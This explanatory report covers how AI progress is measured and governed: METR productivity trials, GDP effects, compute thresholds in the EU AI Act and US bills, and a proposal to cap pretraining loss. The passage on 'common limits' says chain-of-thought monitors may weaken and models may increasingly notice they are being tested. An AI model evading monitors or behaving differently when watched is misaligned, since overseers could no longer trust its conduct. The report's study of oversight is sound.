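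*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI made developers' tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code unusually well.

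METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included a slight slowdown.

By then METR no longer trusted its own method. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

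When developers hold back tasks from a trial, the results can miss a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI is no help with six of them but cuts the other four to two hours each. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer submits only the six tasks on which AI is no help, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, especially for the most enthusiastic AI users. This kind of trial also becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

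Asking people how much AI helps them is easy but unreliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Revenue and GDP

AI companies' revenue, which shows what customers will pay, has grown very quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists based on work mostly finished in June, reports that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. OpenAI and Microsoft once tied the achievement of AGI to about $100 billion in profits.

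But revenue can understate progress, because competition passes much of the benefit to customers. Anthropic charges $40 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) written by Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. A customer who buys the same amount of text pays 20% less for a model that completes more than twice as many RLI projects. Import AI describes a study that tried to correct for such changes. It valued the American "AI economy" at about $250 billion in 2025 and put its growth at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. That growth rate depends heavily on how the researchers value a better model.

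Revenue can also overstate usefulness, since people pay for what they believe helps them. The developers in METR's first trial might well have paid for tools that were slowing them down.

National statistics show even less economic effect. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the extra spending encouraged by the rise in the stock market brought the effect to about 0.6%.

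These figures reflect the cost of building AI and investors' hopes for it. They exclude the value of the work AI does, because Furman left out productivity gains, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large". If the boom ended, Furman's model would show slower growth even if AI kept improving. Such estimates are therefore a poor measure of AI's ability, whether they rise or fall.

Headline numbers can also differ widely because they measure different things. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites Furman's earlier estimate that data centres and related investment produced roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure is a share of half a year's growth, while the 0.3% is the difference in size between the actual economy and a simulated one without the boom.

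Productivity, the output from each hour of work, comes closer to measuring what AI contributes, but economists disagree about what happened to it in 2025. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that productivity growth doubled that year and that the economy is following a "J-curve", in which businesses first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology and see the benefits later. The Economist put productivity growth at about 1.9%, slightly below its long-run average. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI, and CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how fully businesses were using their existing resources.

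### Transformative AI

Some forecasters define the AI they want to predict by its economic effect. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition by transforming science even if it had no common sense. The ability to hold any human conversation would not be enough unless it led to a change that large.

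In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague, quantified the idea by defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Cotra chose tenfold because growth had sped up by about that much over the industrial revolution. A tenfold increase would raise growth from 2% or 3% a year to between 20% and 30%. At 25%, the economy would double in about three years.

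This definition avoids the dispute over which human abilities count, and it concerns something that matters whatever AI is like inside. The condition about profitable use separates what the software could do from how quickly businesses adopt it, but it also makes the definition harder to check. Nobody can observe growth under full adoption, and by the time actual growth reached 20% a year, the transition would be well under way.

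### How late the warning comes

The main objection to economic measures is that economic value lags behind AI's abilities. Businesses adopt new technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about AGI, and statisticians then need time to collect the results. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

The contrast between RLI and GDP supports the objection, though less strongly than 41.3% suggests. Furman's estimates run only to the third quarter of 2026, so they cannot reflect a model released in November. July's 15.8% is the fairer comparison. Between October 2025 and July 2026 the index rose sixfold while economists still disagreed about whether AI had affected productivity, so a government that waited for a clear sign in GDP would have missed the entire rise.

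Slow adoption is only part of the reason. AI that succeeds only occasionally may not be worth using. Suppose a professional would charge $200 for a project, an AI attempt costs $50, and checking the result costs another $30. A client who tries the AI first pays $80, plus the professional's $200 if the AI fails. The expected cost is $248 if the AI has a 16% chance of success and $198 if it has a 41% chance, so trying it first saves money only when the chance is above 40%.

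In this example, AI ability can more than double with no economic effect before using AI becomes profitable. Real clients have different costs, so they would not all switch at once. But an economy with many similar jobs could change quickly after a long period in which the statistics showed almost no effect.

Defenders of economic measures reply that actual use avoids the flaws that can inflate benchmark scores. An AI model may have seen similar problems in training, an AI judge may overrate its work, or a human grader may reward its layout. But a client who needs a bathroom built will eventually notice if the 3D design is useless. METR's first trial is good evidence for this view, since the developers' tools did well on coding benchmarks but slowed their real work.

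The trial also shows that people's use of AI tools is not enough evidence that the tools help, because the developers were using them and still misjudged their effect. Someone has to measure what people produce with and without AI. Economic evidence is therefore most valuable for checking claims that AI is already useful and for tracking economic dangers, such as widespread job losses. It is poorly suited to triggering safeguards that must be ready before a model is released.

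### Harm that leaves no economic trace

AI could create several dangers without visibly changing revenue or GDP. A person trying to make a biological weapon or a criminal looking for flaws in a hospital's software might need only one AI subscription. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed a new family of models as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity, while economists were still looking for AI's effect on productivity.

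Safeguards further reduce how much dangerous abilities show up in measures of economic value, because careful companies limit sales of those abilities. Anthropic, for example, sends many questions about biology and hacking from Fable 5.2 to less capable models and restricts its most advanced hacking abilities to approved customers. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research may also sell nothing new for months, even though its next model will arrive sooner.

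RLI also gives little warning of these dangers, although it measures ability directly. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the best published score on the index was about 4%. The index was not designed to cover freelance work in hacking or biology.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that AI will earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where the strongest models pay off most, so a benchmark should not weight industries by their share of GDP. Their measure of economic value covers cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, along with finance, law and chip design, but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November. A regulator would also need the separate results for each of the eleven fields.

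## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

European and American lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute because a developer can calculate it in advance. Economic measures change too late for rules that must apply before a model's release. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the American laws use 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Estimating a model's training compute

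A language model contains a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and learns from text divided into tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute, *C*, is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. To predict each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

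Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is almost four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below both thresholds.

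Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips for the larger model. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta used, and Meta achieved roughly 40% of that. Multiplying these figures gives 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 16% more than the first estimate. The difference doesn't matter here, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

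Outsiders can make much larger errors. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards *N*. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of the European threshold. Someone who used the total number of parameters would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

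The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate text during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt. Companies seldom publish the number of attempts.

### The European presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines by their "high-impact capabilities". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary by its research service, describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The Commission can assess high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total, which makes compute a substitute for capabilities that are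 harder to measure.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

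A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the compute condition. It must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

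There is no reliable public count of models above 10<sup>25</sup>. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) attributes a count of more than 30 to Epoch AI, although the same website gave 12 a month earlier. The difference probably comes from counting methods, since Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 such models by mid-2025. The number is likely to be considerably higher now. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

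The Commission can change the figure without a new law and has considered doing so since at least July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had not committed to a new figure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mainly postponed other duties and added new prohibitions. The threshold appears to be unchanged.

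### American laws and bills

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to American policy. Companies training a model above it had to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states then adopted the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

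California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers.

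New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure and also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours and notes that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A revenue threshold can complement a compute threshold in these rules, but it creates a gap if developers below it are exempt. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the draft's successor, calls this the "Ilya loophole", because a laboratory with ample investment but no sales could train a leading model without having any obligations under the law.

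The successor was Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Its July 2026 version closed the gap by applying the basic duties to anyone who crosses the compute threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) describes two further tiers, based on revenue and on AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
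| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside organisation that continually assesses the company's safety measures |

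*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. The bill uses compute to determine which developers it covers. Under its strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model, whatever the developer's revenue, by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. In the bill, a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

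The July version would also have let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. An earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required government testing above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could change only with Congress's approval.

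By December 2026, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

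Neither this comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of SAFE, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), gives a numerical trigger for the two newer proposals. SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so officials could limit it to slow development, as well as use it to decide whom the law covers. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the bill's biggest problem because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

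### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Compute has practical advantages over tests of ability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can detect compute, measure it and deny people access to it, and that only a few companies supply the necessary chips. Large training runs need thousands of these chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide from a government that is looking for them. A capable model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

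A developer can also predict, before training starts, when it will reach each threshold. A developer using 16,000 H100 chips at 40% of their maximum speed would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 18 days and 10<sup>26</sup> after about six months.

Compute also roughly tracks ability, because developers who train larger models on more text have generally got more capable ones. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cautions that ability is an imperfect indicator of risk. A compute threshold therefore relies on two uncertain inferences, from compute to ability and from ability to harm.

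For this reason, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute only as an "initial filter" that selects models for further testing. Evaluators then test what those models can do, and the results determine which protections they need. Most developers avoid this process, which saves them and the regulator money. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and do not want most legal requirements to depend on it. Liability for harm, for example, should be the same whether a model used 10<sup>24</sup> operations or 10<sup>26</sup>.

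Some advocates would give compute thresholds much more weight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, would use compute to decide when they should intervene. It argues that compute is objective and lets governments act before a model has uncontrollable abilities. It concedes that the measure is indirect and recommends that experts revise the limits regularly. But if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a first filter only subjects it to some extra tests, while a pause would stop the project. Heim and Koessler's argument supports using compute as a first filter but gives little support to using it to trigger a pause.

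### More ability under the same limit

The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects fixed compute thresholds even as a general strategy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can make a model more capable in several ways without crossing a threshold.

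The most general way to stay below a compute threshold is to find better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> three years later, a 23-fold reduction. Their estimate of the halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months, which implies a reduction of between 6-fold and almost 150-fold. Even a 6-fold reduction would allow a developer to match a model just above the 2023 threshold while staying well below it.

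Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can have the same effect more directly. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of such output would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a fifth of the European threshold. The formula leaves out the computing used to train the larger model, on which the small one depends. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered distilled copies of frontier models if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million.

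Further training can add abilities with little additional compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. The California law counts fine-tuning, but a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still be below the threshold after a 1% increase. Reinforcement learning can use far more compute, and where it does, the model may eventually cross the threshold if the law counts all training rather than only pretraining. The same number of operations can produce very different abilities depending on how the developer divides them between pretraining and later training.

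None of these totals include inference compute, which is the compute used while a model answers. Inference compute can affect a model's abilities even when it is tiny compared with training compute. Running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B a thousand times on a problem, with a million tokens produced each time, takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations at two operations per parameter per token. That is less than one part in 40,000 of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

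*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough extra inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as the models above it. But performance can level off until researchers find better ways to use the extra compute, so a GPT-4-level model might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold increase. The paper also explains that counting inference toward the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer does not know when training ends. One possible fix is to keep the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and add a lower one for some systems.

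These objections apply even when compute is used only as a first filter. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter caught by mistake, but nobody is required to run those tests on a dangerous model that it missed. Better algorithms, distillation and inference-time compute can all cause the filter to miss dangerous models. The European Commission can partly address this by designating a model below the threshold, but officials first need a reason to suspect it. SB 53 gives California no such power, so a model trained with just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls outside the law regardless of its capabilities. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year, but changing them requires new legislation.

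The best defense of a compute threshold is that new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Models trained with less compute catch up later, and by then regulators may know what to look for. This protection depends on regulators using the interval to prepare and on the leading developers continuing to rely on very large training runs. It weakens once a dangerous ability can be reproduced with little compute, because many more developers could soon have it while staying below the threshold.

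### Raising or lowering the threshold

Over time, a fixed threshold develops two problems that call for opposite corrections. The first is that it covers more and more models as hardware improves and companies spend more, including many far behind the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028, with the number added each year rising. Regulators could run short of staff to supervise them all, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

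As algorithms improve, models may need less training compute each year to reach a given level of danger, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. France and Germany's proposal to raise the European threshold would ease the burden on companies but make it easier for dangerous models to fall below it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was also biased toward a higher threshold, since it allowed officials to raise the figure but not lower it.

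A threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that a relative threshold would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable and its attention on the leading developers. But it would stop covering older models even though they had become no safer. Developers also could not be sure where the threshold would be when their training runs ended. A moving threshold suits a rule about unfamiliar abilities better than one about a known danger, such as help with making a virus.

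Pretraining loss, a proposed replacement for compute, would reflect better algorithms as well as larger training runs. For known dangers, directly testing a model for the dangerous ability would be more informative than measuring either loss or compute.

### What outsiders can observe

Training compute is hard to hide from a government with access to data centres, but companies can easily keep it from the public. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the model files. These 19 included every closed system from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had an estimate.

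The records of ability had the opposite gap, since METR had measured time horizons for 26 of the 62 systems and all 26 were closed. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, so forecasters have only those seven direct comparisons for predicting how much longer AI's tasks will become as training compute grows.

Costa chose the systems partly for their importance and partly because they had the records the analysis needed, so the percentages do not describe all AI models. The pattern is still informative because companies decide whether to publish their compute, and the ones that keep it secret include those with the strongest models. A forecaster therefore has no good reason to assume the missing figures are random. The seven systems also differ in their algorithms, data and use of inference compute, so a smooth line through them would not show that more training compute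 caused the longer horizons.

The audit found a related problem in the time horizons. Seven systems had results on both METR's original tasks and their replacement, Time Horizon 1.1. Across those systems, each doubling of the old horizon corresponded to multiplying the new one by about 2.3. If this held generally, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones, with no change in the AI systems. The sample is small, and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to no difference. But a forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting them could mistake a change of test for faster progress.

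Developers' private records may be much more complete, as Costa acknowledges. The European Commission can demand a provider's documents to check its compute estimate, and a similar power would let American regulators verify which developers had crossed 10<sup>26</sup>. Independent forecasters have no such access, so as companies stop publishing their training compute, it becomes less useful for public forecasts even if it still works as a legal threshold.

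## The proposal to limit AI by pretraining loss, and the benchmark indices set against it

A compute threshold can miss a powerful model if its developer trained it efficiently. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the figure at which the American laws begin to apply. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier.

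Two weeks earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies limit a different quantity, pretraining loss, which also reflects better training methods. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and used an index of benchmark scores to show it.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. The average over *N* tokens is

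*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *q*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token. Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, so *L* also goes by the name of log-perplexity.

Suppose a text begins "She locked the front" and continues "door and left". Two invented models might do as follows:

| Next token | Probability from model A | Loss of A | Probability from model B | Loss of B |
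|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| door | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| left | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Average** | | **0.77** | | **0.34** |

The perplexities are 2.15 and 1.41. Model A's perplexity of 2.15 means that its predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Developers calculate perplexity on text they have kept out of training, because a model could have memorised text it was trained on.

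A lower loss usually goes with better answers, but not always. Veličković (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, warns against blindly trusting perplexity to choose between models. It can mislead when a model is overconfident, for example. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine of them and 0.001 on the tenth, for an average loss of 0.79. The second gives the right answer 0.6 on eight and 0.4 on two, for a loss of 0.59. The second model has the lower loss, although it favours the right answer on one fewer question.

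### Why prediction might measure intelligence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a token that a model gives probability *q* can be stored in about −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits, if whoever decodes it has the same model. The three tokens above would take 3.3 bits with model A and 1.5 bits with model B.

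A model can learn simple regularities first, such as which words tend to follow "front". After that, it can lower its loss further only by capturing more of whatever produced the text. Following the mathematics helps it predict the last line of a proof, and finding a bug helps it predict how a programmer fixed it. Calculating the loss requires no human score, so the scale does not end at human parity.

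The idea of defining intelligence without reference to people is older than today's language models. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

Here *π* is the agent and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The formula defines an agent's intelligence as the sum of its expected rewards across all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

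Nobody can compute Υ, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Υ is useful here because it separates predicting what actions will lead to from choosing well among them. An agent needs both abilities to earn reward in an unfamiliar environment. Loss measures how well a model predicts text that it had no part in choosing, while much of its ability to choose actions comes from reinforcement learning.

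### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, gave the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model before post-training, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to the figures. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after a break in February 2026.

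Many well-known advances came on the flat part of the curve. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came almost three years apart (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also date from this period. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came on the steep part. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model with the same pretraining, solved it.

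Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression, and expects more "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this corresponds to a perplexity of about two. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, or about sixteen months at the pace of 2026. But Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be, and thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which earlier abilities would appear at which loss.

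What the sudden fall implies about future progress depends on its cause. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman had described the pretrained model of March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. On this account, the steep fall makes up for the flat period before it, and the average over both is a better guide to the long-run pace. Since GPT-3.5, loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about double the earlier slope rather than seven times it.

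Anthropic's figures offer some support for gw. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was flat. METR now estimates that OpenAI's loss is falling four to ten times faster than before, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is unstable because the earlier slope was so close to zero.

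The measurement may also have exaggerated the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, noting that recent models have trained more heavily on code, so a test on code may favour them. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of held-out data, though thezvi doubts that this explains the pattern.

### Common limits

Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits", defined by perplexity and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. He expects chain-of-thought monitors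 to work less well as loss falls, and models to notice more often that someone is testing them.

The proposal is an if-then commitment in which reaching a given pretraining loss triggers a requirement for progress in monitoring. It does not set the first limit. When critics raised problems, OpenAI researchers answered that they had not made a specific proposal.

Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra, who had analysed the curve for METR, called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Loss also has a practical advantage over most tests of ability because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore predict when it would reach a limit.

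On 30 November, Altman and Brockman framed the same idea in terms of human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, with perplexity as the suggested measure. This framing is easier for the public to understand, but no point on the loss scale usefully represents human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which could do very little else as well as a person. Finding out how far a model with a given loss exceeds people would require testing it on other tasks.

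### How to build a capability index

Kaplan's evidence against relying on loss comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Averaging the scores would not work, because developers rarely test every model on the same benchmarks, and a model not tested on the hard ones would look better than it was.

The ECI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

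*σ*(*a*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a*<sub>*b*</sub> is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

This example uses two invented models and three tests, with *a*<sub>*b*</sub> = 1 for each test. Model A took only the easy and medium tests, and model B took only the medium and hard ones. The scores in brackets are predictions.

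| Test | Model A | Model B | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 88% | (95%) | −2 |
| Medium | 50% | 73% | 0 |
| Hard | (12%) | 27% | 2 |

Both models took the medium test, so its difficulty can be set to 0. Model A scored 50% on it, which makes A's capability 0. Model B scored 73%, which is *σ*(1), so B's capability is 1. A's 88% on the easy test is *σ*(2), so that test's difficulty is −2. B's 27% on the hard test is *σ*(−1), so that test's difficulty is 2. The method can now predict each model's score on the test it didn't take. With hundreds of models and benchmarks, a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

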